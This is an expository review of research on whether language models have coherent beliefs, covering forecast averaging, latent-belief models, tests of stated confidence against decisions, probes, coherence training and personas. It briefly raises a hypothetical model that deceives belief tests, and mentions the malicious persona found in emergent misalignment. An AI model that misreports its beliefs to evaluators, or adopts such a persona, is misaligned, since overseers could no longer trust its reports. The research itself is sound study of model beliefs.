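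The format did not reliably reduce bias. Of 45 tests Jhang had specified in advance, 11 confirmed the predicted direction. Only one of those 11 effects exceeded the minimum size Jhang had set as meaningful, and it was an increase in error.

A follow-up experiment asked for five estimates, either with or without weights, on problems where Bayes' rule gives the right answer. Asking for weights increased the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Once a model had given weights, whether Jhang used them changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the request itself had made the estimates worse. Asking for weights also widened the gap between answers to different framings of the same problem by 3.88 points.

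When a model lists five estimates in one answer, each estimate after the first is conditioned on the earlier ones, so the five are not independent draws. Their spread may therefore reflect what a plausible list of estimates looks like.

### Mixing different models

Different models share fewer errors than repeated answers from one model, but they still share many. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, errors in answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 such answers were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. None of the 4,928 mixtures they tried significantly outperformed repeated answers from the single most accurate model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for multiple-choice questions. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent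 of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

A mixture of forecasts works best if its members are both accurate and different. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested how best to divide five forecasts per question among five models. They tried all 101 permitted combinations on 113 questions from a Metaculus forecasting tournament. The best combination used two forecasts from an open model that they had trained for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts differed most from those of the other commercial models. Leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50 percent earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered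 the score by less than 0.1 points.

These results are less decisive than they look. Aitchison and colleagues had only three forecasts per model, so no five-forecast combination could come from a single model. They also chose the best combination using the same questions they scored it on, and reported no margins of error.

Peng and colleagues ran a harder test of whether two weaker forecasters can match a stronger one without using its forecasts. They arranged 70 language-model forecasters into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 shared questions. In each group, they used the most accurate forecaster as the benchmark and combined every pair of the others, 1,121 pairs in all. For the learned combination rules, they fitted a coefficient for each forecaster on half the questions and tested the pair on the other half.

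| Pooling rule | Groups where some pair matched or beat the benchmark | Pairs that matched or beat the benchmark | Pairs at least as good as both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear | 11 of 16 | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Learned log-odds | 8 of 16 | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Plain average | 8 of 16 | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Average of log-odds | 8 of 16 | 4.6% | 61.5% |

The group counts are for the best pair, which a user would have to identify in advance. A pair chosen at random would have matched the benchmark only 28 percent of the time, even with the best rule. Larger pools added little. Learned linear pooling succeeded in 12 groups with three forecasters and in 11 with either four or five.

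Part of the learned linear rule's advantage may come from the fact that its coefficients need not sum to 1. If both coefficients are 0.4, two forecasts of 0.90 become 0.72, so the rule can correct a shared tendency to give probabilities that are too high. Log-odds pooling can only move such forecasts toward or away from one half.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, allowed the weights to be negative. He asked 15 models about events from the prediction market Manifold, fitted the weights on 160 earlier questions and tested them on 94 that were resolved after all the models' training data ended. The plain average had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always answering one half. The weighted combination scored 0.241. Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so a higher probability from any of them lowered the pooled forecast.

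Douven also found a much simpler formula that did almost as well, with a score of 0.243. It subtracts Claude Haiku 4.5's probability from Gemini Pro's and treats the difference as log-odds. The difference always lies between −1 and 1, so the formula never gives a probability below 0.27 or above 0.73. Much of its advantage over the plain average may therefore come from avoiding confident mistakes.

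Models can also discuss a question before giving a final answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič had copies of the same model debate for three rounds. Their answers converged almost completely, but the error they shared did not shrink. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had groups of three small models from different companies discuss their estimates. The groups' agreed estimates were more accurate than the average of their members' initial ones, both for the number of disks in a jar and for forecasts of the 2026 football World Cup. Groups of copies of one model gained nothing from discussion.

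### Testing forecasters on past events

Most of these experiments used questions whose outcomes were already known. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that information about the outcomes can leak into such tests in many ways, and that good results may not carry over to real forecasting.

Training data can leak the answers to forecasting questions. In Douven's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70 percent of questions resolved before its training data ended and on 44 percent of later ones. On the original set of questions, which included many from before the models' training cutoffs, the average of five small models had a Brier score 35.8 percent worse than the average of ten larger ones. On questions resolved after every cutoff, the gap was 8.9 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth. Weighting models by their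 record on the earlier questions would have rewarded memory as well as forecasting skill.

Web searches can also leak information from after the forecast date, even with a date limit. Alur and colleagues requested information about a company's shares up to July 2024 and received a price from July 2025, because the search had read a page that updates itself. They estimate that 1.65 percent of their search results leaked later information. Removing every suspicious result barely changed the score. But with another model, gpt-oss-120b, about 17 percent of searches leaked information, affecting 57 percent of the questions, and that model appeared to be the best forecaster of all.

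The safest way to test forecasts is to collect them before the events, as Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues did for the World Cup. Alur and colleagues also made forecasts on open prediction markets. On the 64 questions that closed within the following days, their system had a Brier score of 0.1002 and the market prices had 0.1111. With so few questions, this difference is too small to be conclusive.

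Leaks matter less if the aim is to find out what a model believes. A model that has learned the result of an election is not forecasting when it gives the winner a probability of 0.99, but that probability may well reflect what it believes.

### From accuracy to belief

The changes that most improve a pooled forecast tend to make it less representative of any one model's belief. Mixing models adds information from the other models, and learning the weights adds information from past outcomes. Averaging repeated answers to one prompt adds neither, but it improves the forecast least.

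The average of a crowd's forecasts can be more accurate than every member's forecast, even if no member believes it. Suppose half of a panel gives each of 100 events a probability of 0.2, the other half gives each 0.8, and 50 of the events happen. Every panelist has a Brier score of 0.34. Their average is always 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated and scores a better 0.25, although every panelist would reject it. Douven's simple formula departs even further from the forecasts it combines. If Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku both gave an event a probability of 0.95, the formula would return 0.50.

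An inaccurate average can still be a good guide to what a model believes. All 15 models in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Using known answers to correct these estimates somewhat reduced the error of teams of thirty. But if a model gives roughly the same wrong estimate 30 times, the uncorrected average is the better guide to its belief.

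A crowd's average may be accurate because it combines what different people know. But if one model answers the same question ten times without looking anything up, everything in the average comes from that model. If the average predicts better than any of the ten answers, the model apparently holds information that none of them fully expresses.

Similarly, Steegen and colleagues note that the benefit of averaging one person's guesses suggests that people hold knowledge as internal probability distributions and draw their answers from them. *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity* defends a related philosophical view, that having a subjective probability is a matter of how one is disposed to sample. If that is right, the average of many answers could measure someone's credence better than any one answer.

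When the average of a model's answers scores better than the individual answers, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the model holds information, because averaging is guaranteed to beat the mean score of any answers that differ, even random ones. Over many questions, ten runs of one model should have nearly the same score, so their average will usually beat each of them even if the model holds no information.

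Better evidence that a model holds information is that it beats a forecast that uses none. Single runs of Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.1182, while a constant answer of one half would score 0.25. Some of that information came from news searches, but the same system without search still scored 0.1230. The model evidently held a good deal of information about these events, and averaging only made it slightly easier to recover.

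Holding information is still different from believing what follows from it. A hospital's records may contain enough to predict which patients will return within a month, even if no one there has worked it out. A statistician can make accurate predictions by fitting a formula to the records, but the hospital did not already believe those predictions. Averaging a model's answers could likewise combine considerations that the model never brought together.

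One experiment provides weak evidence that a language model does not accept the average of its answers. Alur and colleagues gave a model ten forecasts, with the reasoning behind them, and asked for a final estimate. Its estimates scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, because it gave too much weight to outlying forecasts. If it had already believed the average, it would have had little reason to depart from it. The evidence is weak because the model may have treated the ten forecasts as other people's opinions.

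In Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the models adopted the group's number. The private estimates each model gave after the discussion were more accurate than its initial ones. But each model still had the whole conversation in its context, and a new instance without that text would presumably return to its first estimate. The discussion may have given those instances a new belief, but it did not uncover one the models already held.

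The reply is strongest for an equally weighted average of answers to one prompt, without searches or fitted corrections. If such an average predicts well, it is reasonable to treat it as an estimate of the number around which the model's answers scatter. To count as the model's belief, that number would also have to account for what the model says when the user rewords the question and what it chooses when something depends on the answer, neither of which a Brier score measures.

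## Testing whether one latent belief predicts many answers

Averaging treats a model's answers as interchangeable estimates of one number. Smolin and Wilder instead suppose that a single latent (unobserved) variable, z, underlies everything a model says or chooses about a case. They use many cases to learn how z relates to the answers to each kind of question. For a new case, they infer z from some of the answers and check whether it predicts the others. If one z per case predicts well, an observer can anticipate what the model will do next by attributing that belief to it.

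The drug case shows how this differs from averaging. Suppose a user asks the same model about hundreds of drugs, and its probabilities for approval and non-approval always sum to about 1.15. If the model gives one drug a 0.60 chance of approval and a 0.55 chance of non-approval, averaging treats the 0.60 and the 0.45 implied by the second answer as conflicting estimates of approval. A user who has learned the pattern would expect 0.55 after seeing 0.60, so the second answer fits the first.

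### How the method infers a belief

Each case consists of some evidence and an unknown yes/no fact, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. The latent belief z is a number from 0 to 1, and higher values mean a stronger belief that the answer is yes. When a prompt asks for a probability, Smolin and Wilder treat the reply as a random draw from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over numbers between 0 and 1:

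stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

The stated probabilities are draws with mean z, and they cluster more closely around z when φ is higher. If z is 0.60, they typically differ from it by about 0.11 when φ is 20 and by about 0.03 when φ is 200.

When a prompt asks for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient, the probability that the model acts is given by

logit Pr(act) = α + β logit(z), where β > 0

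The logit of a probability is its log-odds. The model is equally likely to act or refuse when logit(z) equals −α/β, so α and β together set a threshold. With a larger β, the model switches more sharply from refusing to acting. Each prompt has its own α and β, which stay the same across cases. A similar rule covers answers on a five-step scale.

Smolin and Wilder used about 64 percent of the cases to estimate these quantities and the overall distribution of z, 16 percent to decide when to stop fitting, and 20 percent for testing. In each test case, they used Bayes' rule to infer the probable values of z from some of the model's answers, then used those values to predict the remaining answers.

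### One belief with two thresholds

Under this method, a model can have a single belief and still respond differently to equivalent framings. Suppose a doctor asks about screening in two ways. In one, missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one. In the other, the model can accept a bet that gains two points if the patient is sick and loses one point otherwise. Someone who cares only about expected points would act in both cases if their credence exceeded one third. Suppose the model does use a threshold of one third for the error costs but is wary of bets and needs a credence of 0.50 to accept one. With β = 4 for both prompts, again an invented figure, it would act with these probabilities:

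| Latent belief z | Recommends screening | Accepts the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.06 | less than 0.01 |
| 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| 0.70 | more than 0.99 | 0.97 |

When z is 0.40, the model will probably recommend screening and decline the bet, even though both answers come from the same belief. This apparent contradiction helps us estimate z. If the three values in the table were equally likely beforehand, seeing both answers would raise the probability that z is 0.40 from one third to 0.87.

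### Why z cannot explain everything

A single number z can describe any behavior if the rules for interpreting it are flexible enough. For example, the first sixteen binary digits of z could encode sixteen yes/no answers, with a different rule for each prompt that selects the matching digit. This z would reproduce every answer without representing a belief. Similarly, Wilder argues in a blog post that any behavior looks rational if we can attribute sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences to the system, and that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs.

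Requiring β to be positive rules out such tricks, because the probability of acting must then rise with z for every prompt. The experiment had thirteen yes/no decisions per case, which allow 8,192 patterns of answers. If the model followed its thresholds without randomness, only 14 of these patterns could occur, because raising z can only turn refusals into acceptances, one threshold at a time. Randomness makes other patterns possible but unlikely. The rules also can't adapt to individual cases. About 45 fitted numbers must account for some 5,100 training answers from each model in each domain.

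Smolin and Wilder tested whether predictions improved when they allowed a nonlinear relationship between z and the answers or, separately, added a second latent variable. Neither change detectably helped. If the language models had used one belief when betting and another when stating probabilities, the second variable should have improved the predictions.

The decisions alone do not determine the scale of z. If we stretched or shifted the log-odds of every belief, different values of α and β would yield the same choices. The scale comes from the assumption that stated probabilities average to z. In the drug case, a user who tied z to the plain question would get 0.60, and one who tied it to the question about non-approval would get 0.45, with nearly the same predictions. We therefore can't tell from successful predictions which number is the belief.

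Specifying a threshold in the prompt can help test whether a model's stated probabilities guide its choices. Suppose a user tells a model to recommend screening when the probability is at least 20 percent. If its recommendations switch where its stated probabilities pass 20 percent, those probabilities are on the same scale the model uses to choose.

### Results in three domains

The experiment covered 500 cases in each of three domains and nine models, from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to GPT-5.6 Terra.

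| Domain | Evidence | Unknown fact | Basic decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | A patient's health and demographic data | Whether the patient has the disease | Whether to screen |
| Werewolf, a game of hidden roles | The game so far, as one player sees it | Whether another player is a werewolf | Whether to vote that player out |
| Social science | Materials from an experiment with two conditions | Whether condition A has the higher average outcome | Which condition to prioritize in a follow-up |

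Three of the sixteen prompts asked how likely the fact was, one as a number, one as a choice of five ranges and one on a verbal scale. Another asked for the basic decision. The other twelve presented each of four thresholds (5, 10, 20 and 33.3 percent) as a stated probability, as costs of errors and as a bet.

In the main test, Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict all thirteen decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the probability answers. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90 percent of the variance in the answers (R²). Weaker models scored much lower.

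For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. This share is a ratio of concordances, each measured above the chance level of 0.5. If all the answers gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93 percent. A user of a strong model therefore gains little by asking fifteen more questions of this kind. In weaker models, the stated probability was a considerably poorer summary of the other answers.

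A harder test left no room for a separate threshold in each framing. It used one α and one β for all framings:

logit Pr(act) = α + β(logit(z) − logit(τ))

Here τ is the threshold implied by the prompt. Smolin and Wilder fitted the rule to two framings in two domains, then applied it to the third framing in the third domain. Predictions for the most capable models remained accurate, with an R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate than in the original test.

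The fitted thresholds explain the contrast. GPT-5.6 Terra's were close to the thresholds it was told to use, however the prompt presented them. Weaker models' thresholds depended on the framing, and Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but may not hold them as probabilities. Terra's stated probabilities agree with its thresholds, which is good evidence that both are on the same scale, at least up to 33.3 percent, the highest threshold tested.

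High concordance is weaker evidence that the answers come from a single latent belief. Two doctors who read the same files would mostly agree about which patients are more likely to be sick, so one doctor's probabilities would predict the other's decisions fairly well. Some of z's predictive success must also come from facts in the file that any competent reader would notice. An experimenter could estimate how much by measuring how well one model's probabilities predict another model's decisions. Answers given after the same stretch of reasoning generally predicted each other better than answers given after different reasoning about the same case, which is some evidence that z reflects more than the file.

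The sixteen prompts also did not test for the kinds of disagreement found in the drug case, since none asked for the probability that the fact was false or gave the model a persona. The results show that a strong model's probabilities and choices are consistent with each other when the payoffs and the form of the answer change, but not whether they would stay consistent across negations and personas.

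### Whether stated probabilities account for decisions

Yamin and colleagues test whether the probability a model states could be the belief behind its decisions, rather than inferring a hidden number. They asked the model about patients in four medical tasks. In one conversation it gave the probability that a patient had a condition, and in another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred. Their two tests don't require knowing how the model weighs different errors.

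The first test is whether the stated probability contains all the information about the patient's condition that the model uses to decide. Suppose a model gives every patient in a group a 0.30 probability of being sick but diagnoses only half of them. If 40 percent of the diagnosed patients are sick and 20 percent of the others are, the model's decisions use information about who is sick that the stated probability leaves out. The second test is whether a higher stated probability moves the model's choices toward actions that are better if the patient is sick.

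Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both tests, its behavior is indistinguishable from that of some roughly rational decision maker who really holds the stated probabilities. They describe this as failing to refute the reported belief, which is weaker than proving it, since a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass both tests.

All sixteen combinations of model and task failed the first test, but most of the failures were small. Using the model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by 15 percent on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5 to 6 percent for DeepSeek R1 and two versions of GPT-5. Nine combinations clearly passed the second test, one clearly failed (Llama diagnosing children with fever), and the other six were compatible with passing.

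Failing the first test doesn't prove the model knows more than it states, because the test assumes the model's preferences are the same for every patient. Suppose a model is more cautious with older patients, and the older patients in the 0.30 group are sick more often. Its decisions will then predict sickness even if 0.30 is its actual belief about every patient in the group. Yamin and colleagues make this assumption deliberately, because if preferences could differ for each patient, they could justify any behavior.

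They also found that a model's probabilities can guide its decisions without being coherent. When they checked the stated probabilities against the law of total probability, the errors were usually much larger than those of a statistical model trained on the true probabilities. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on the coherence test.

### When confidence and choices diverge

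Other experiments have found much larger gaps. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how confident they were about future events, then showed them a market's probabilities and asked them to bet. No model chose, in more than 79 percent of its bets, the side that its own confidence favored, and the GPT models chose the opposite side more often than not.

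The new evidence from the market price can't easily explain such reversals. A model with a credence of 0.70 might reasonably lower it to 0.50 after seeing a market price of 0.40, but it should still bet on the event. Most of the models could also work out a good bet, since GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly on a fair coin.

Yet each model mostly bet on the same side whether it was told to maximize money or the logarithm of money, with a correlation of about 0.90. This consistency could come from a latent belief that differs from the model's stated confidence, or from a fixed habit, such as always backing the market's favorite. Telling these apart would require varying the price and checking whether each model switches sides at a consistent price.

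In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined a simpler choice, whether to answer an exam question or abstain. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost λ points, and abstaining earned nothing. To maximize expected points, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), about 0.99 when λ is 100. Models almost never abstained, however large the penalty. On very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's decisions matched what its own confidence required only 26 percent of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

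Their stated confidence stayed about the same as the penalty rose, so the failure seems to lie in how the models used the payoffs. In the latent-variable model, z stayed about the same, but the threshold did not rise as it should have. This is compatible with a stable belief but is poor evidence for one, because the choices of a model that nearly always answers reveal almost nothing about what it believes. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Terra may be due to a difference in model strength or in the task. The thresholds in Smolin and Wilder's task never exceeded one third, whereas answering under a penalty of 10 requires a confidence of 0.91.

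A model's stated beliefs can also differ from its actions in the middle of a task. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) found this by comparing the beliefs that models stated during a hidden-information chess game with the moves they made at the same moment.

Even when stated confidence and choices agree, the number they share may not be a degree of belief. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer a question, report their confidence, and then decide whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Confidence was more closely related to that decision than to whether the answer was right. The z in Smolin and Wilder's study could similarly measure how readily a model acts rather than what it believes. In the kidney and Werewolf domains, acting always meant treating the fact as true, by screening, voting the player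 out or accepting the bet. Adding bets that pay if the patient is healthy would help to separate belief from readiness to act, because a model that acts readily whatever it believes would accept bets on both sides.

### Looking for the belief in the activations

Some researchers look for the shared number inside the network. In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a probe that learns from coherence instead of from labeled truths. It reads the activations for a claim and for its negation and converts them into two numbers, q and q′. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* gives the penalty that training minimizes:

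(q + q′ − 1)² + min(q, q′)²

The first term is zero if the two numbers sum to 1. The second term rewards decisive answers, because without it a probe that always gave 0.5 would have a perfect score. It also makes the probe unsuitable for measuring a moderate credence. Values of 0.60 and 0.40 have a penalty of 0.16, while 1 and 0 have none, so training pushes the probe away from 0.60 even if that is the model's actual credence.

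*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* proposes extending the method to several rephrasings of each claim, to logically linked claims, and to separate probes for different layers of the network. The distance from all these numbers to the nearest coherent set would replace the first term. The reasoning is that a model's beliefs may arise from many internal heuristics that sometimes conflict, and that each probe picks up one of them. If the distance is near zero, we might say the model has beliefs about these claims. If it is large, either the model has no such beliefs or the probes failed to find the right heuristics.

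Requiring coherence rules out some candidates for the model's belief, but it can't identify whose opinion a probe has found. Suppose a network represents how likely the drug's maker would say approval is. That probability could stay the same when the user rewords a claim, change correctly when the user negates it, and obey the rules for "and" and "or". A probe trained for coherence could pick up that probability as easily as the model's own.

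A number found in the activations is a better candidate for a belief if it also guides behavior. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* with gpt-oss-20b, an open model. The model had to cross a small grid, pick up a key and unlock a door. They used probes to read where the model believed it was and whether it believed it had the key, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each situation. They could then calculate how much less valuable each move was than the best one available, given the decoded beliefs.

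Reasoning before a move reduced this loss from 0.467 to 0.268 on average, meaning the moves became more consistent with the decoded beliefs. But the beliefs decoded after reasoning were less precise. In situations it had not seen in training, the probe identified the exact square 34.8 percent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 percent afterward. In three of the failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. Editing the activations gave only limited control over the next move, but inserting reasoning from another decision redirected it.

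A weak effect from such edits could mean that the probe found only part of what guides the action. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) responds to this objection to its own probe experiments by noting that the gap also appears with beliefs that models state in words, which don't require a probe.

### Training a model to follow one belief

If a model's answers do not follow a single belief, developers can train it until they do. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* reports an attempt with six open models of 2 to 12 billion parameters. In one example, the model estimates the chance that a student will drop out and decides whether to offer support. The penalty is 100 for needless support and 1,000 for a missed dropout, so support is worthwhile if the chance of dropping out is at least 100/1,100, or about 9 percent.

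Before training, when the models answered without reasoning first, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they stated in the same reply. Mentioning payoffs also moved their probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24, after allowing for random variation. The researchers then trained each model to state the average probability it had given when payoffs weren't mentioned, and to choose the action that this probability implied. They never used actual outcomes as targets.

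Training reduced the shift caused by payoffs to between 0.02 and 0.12, even in domains it had not covered. It improved decisions less reliably. When training excluded a whole class of framings, such as bets and trades, models that answered without reasoning still contradicted their own probabilities in 16 to 43 percent of decisions framed in those ways.

The models' success in new domains supports the view that training can reveal a belief. They could not have memorized probabilities for cases they had never seen, so they seem to have learned to give the estimate they would have given without payoffs. But the researchers chose to treat the answer without payoffs as the right one. In the drug case, a developer could use the same method to train every answer toward 0.60, using the plain question as the reference, or toward 0.45, using the question about non-approval as the reference. Either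 choice would make the model consistent, whatever it believed before training.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one conversation, with their earlier answers visible. The probabilities of the options drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. A coherent forecaster's probabilities should not drift in a predictable direction (the martingale property), because someone who expects to be more confident later should already be more confident now. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model has a coherent "true" belief that it can't access immediately, and they train it to start from the distribution it would otherwise reach later.

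The researchers' own results cast doubt on this interpretation. On a test of everyday reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B was right 78 percent of the time when asked once, but only 50 percent when they used its long runs of repeated answers. If the distribution it settles into were its true belief, its first answer would somehow be much more accurate than the belief behind it. Accuracy recovered when the prompt began with five independent answers from the model. A more natural explanation is that listing answers is a different task, in which early answers influence later ones.

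The martingale property also doesn't require a belief. Suppose an urn contains one white ball and one black ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same color. The share of white balls has the martingale property exactly and eventually settles, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 1, and a second run would almost certainly settle at a different value. The final share results from the early draws and was not fixed at the start.

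Dragonevskiy proposes another training objective, limiting the losses a model would incur from Dutch books. Many sets of probabilities can satisfy this objective, as with any objective that rewards only coherence, and it doesn't favor the set closest to what the model believed before.

A better way to find out whether training revealed a belief is to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's bets. Suppose that after training, the model gives the drug's approval a probability of 0.53 however the user asks, and is equally consistent about hundreds of other drugs. If these new probabilities predict the original model's bets better than the original model's own answers or their average do, training probably made an existing belief easier to read. If they predict only the trained model's bets, training probably created the belief.

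## Which entity could hold the belief

Two conflicting answers are a contradiction only if the same believer gave both. In the drug case, every answer came from a separate conversation. The probability of approval was 0.60 when asked for directly, but the answer about non-approval implied 0.45. Whether these contradict each other depends on what counts as the believer.

The table shows how four candidates would change the description of the case.

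| Candidate | The Assistant's 0.60 and 0.45 | The reviewer's 0.30 and the investor's 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | One believer in conflict with itself | One believer, in conflict with itself or acting two parts |
| A single conversation | Two believers who disagree | Two believers |
| A persona within one conversation | Two believers who disagree | Two believers |
| A persona across conversations | One believer in conflict with itself | Two believers, or one if the Assistant is acting both parts |

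The second and third candidates differ only when the persona changes during a conversation. If another persona replaces the Assistant halfway through, the conversation still has one believer on the second view, but two in succession on the third.

### The case for the conversation

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a virtual entity that exists through the memory of one conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. Chalmers ascribes only "quasi-beliefs" to this entity. By the definition quoted in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025), a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behavior as that of something with the belief. Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of an apartment qualifies. Speaking of quasi-beliefs lets us set aside whether language models really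 have beliefs, but we still have to decide which system's behavior to interpret.

Beckmann and Butlin summarize Chalmers's three reasons for rejecting the model itself as the holder of the belief. First, a model is an abstract function, which need not be running anywhere. Second, it does not change during a conversation, whereas the thing the user talks to takes in what the user says. Third, it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs describes it. We can easily answer the first reason by considering only models that are running on computers. The third depends on how much the answers vary. Smolin and Wilder found that, for strong models, one number per case predicted answers to sixteen different prompts well.

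Hardware is a poor candidate because a company may process one reply in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip serves many users at once. The online essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* describes Chalmers's comparison with a shopping cart on a retailer's website. Many servers may run the cart, but the customer uses a single, real cart.

For Chalmers, the believer is a "thread", a series of processing steps in which each step receives the conversation so far from the one before. A thread can survive a change of model, as when a service sends one question to a fast model and the next to a reasoning model. Beckmann and Butlin disagree, because the new model can't use the intermediate results that the old one stored as it read the conversation, and has to build its own from the transcript. A network stores these results for every token it reads and draws on them when it predicts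 later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a prediction made after 100 earlier tokens uses 64,000 connections to stored results. These can carry something like a plan. When Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", a representation of the word "rabbit" was active before the line began.

Beckmann and Butlin conclude that switching models probably replaces one mind with another. Suppose a service's fast model assigns a probability of 0.60 to approval, and its reasoning model then assigns 0.55 to non-approval in the same conversation. On Chalmers's view, one believer has contradicted itself, whereas on Beckmann and Butlin's, a second believer has read the first one's answer and disagrees with it.

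The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks no believer lasts through a conversation. The online essay quotes his comparison with a patient who sees a different doctor at each appointment. Each doctor reads a full transcript of the earlier appointments, but this does not make them one person. If Birch is right, even two answers in the same conversation come from separate processing events, so a conflict between them is not one believer contradicting itself. The essay replies that doctors have different brains and different lives outside the appointment, while every step of a conversation uses the same weights and the same text. The stored results strengthen this reply because they connect the steps by much more than a transcript.

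A model's apparent beliefs reverse at once when a user tells it to act as a villain, so Congdon thinks they are better described as context-dependent predictions than as beliefs. This is a good reason not to treat every sentence in a conversation as a belief. But an actor's lines can change just as quickly without the actor's own beliefs changing, and the models that Sturgeon and colleagues prompted to play historical figures mostly dropped the figures' false beliefs when challenged.

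### Personas as believers

Beckmann and Butlin propose two further candidates. On the instance-persona view, a mind lasts as long as one persona is active in a conversation. On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms that produce a model's behavior whenever a given persona is active. The Assistant would then be one mind, present in every conversation where the model behaves as the Assistant.

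They reserve the word "persona" for stable characters that a model tends to settle into and resists leaving. The evidence is strongest for the Assistant and for the malicious character that appears in emergent misalignment. They also consider "Aura", a character that describes itself as conscious and can emerge over a long conversation. By this standard, the skeptical reviewer and the enthusiastic investor are probably shallow roles that the Assistant plays. The reviewer's 0.30 and the investor's 0.80 would then be things the Assistant says in those roles, and would not conflict with its own 0.60.

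Their own small experiment suggests that a persona can persist through the stored results as well as through the text. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation that had led it to behave like Aura, then shifted the stored results for its earlier replies toward the Assistant without changing the text. They asked each version ten times who it was. The unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited one always called itself a "language model".

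This shows that personas have some internal basis, but not that they have their own beliefs. If they did, what the network represents as true should depend on which persona is active. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Lampinen and colleagues that found it does, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues found that it changed little with prompted roles and more with emergent misalignment. The distinction between shallow roles and stable personas might reconcile these findings.

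The main difficulty for the instance-persona view is that a new persona inherits the old one's memories. If a user tells the Assistant that an advisory panel voted against the drug and the persona then changes to Aura, Aura has the same information. Beckmann and Butlin compare this with Phineas Gage, a railroad worker whose personality changed radically after an iron rod passed through his brain. People generally regard him as one person who changed. If we treat the conversation the same way, a single believer would have changed its probability from 0.60 as the Assistant to 0.30 as Aura.

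The model-persona view has the opposite problem, since information from one conversation doesn't reach another. Suppose two users, in separate conversations, give Aura credible but incompatible news. On this view, a single mind would then believe both a claim and its negation. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this is no stranger than a person having different beliefs at different times, because different experiences explain the difference in both cases.

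That reply does not apply to the drug case, where both conversations contained the same file and only the wording of the question differed. A difference in evidence therefore cannot explain why one answer implied 0.60 and the other 0.45. Anyone who thinks the Assistant is one mind across conversations should count this conflict as a fault in its beliefs or its reports. The one-mind view also comes closest to allowing a model-level belief. Beckmann and Butlin note that if training left the Assistant as the only persona a model could adopt, there would be one mind per model.

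### Separate conversations and shared ones

If each conversation holds its own beliefs, answers should be more coherent within conversations than between them. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested this in *From Prompts to Posteriors* with three models and questions about future events. They wrote ten sets of questions for each of three rules, on negations, paraphrases and thresholds (meeting a stricter threshold must not be more probable than meeting a looser one).

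When the models answered each question in a separate conversation, they broke the rules in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35 percent chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88 percent chance that it would not. It also gave a higher probability that Russia would control at least 75 percent of the Donbass region than that it would control at least 70 percent. When the questions came one after another in a single conversation, Gemini broke the rules in 10 percent of the sets, and Gemma 4 31B broke them in only one of 30. Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model that does not reason before answering, also improved but was less coherent than the other two.

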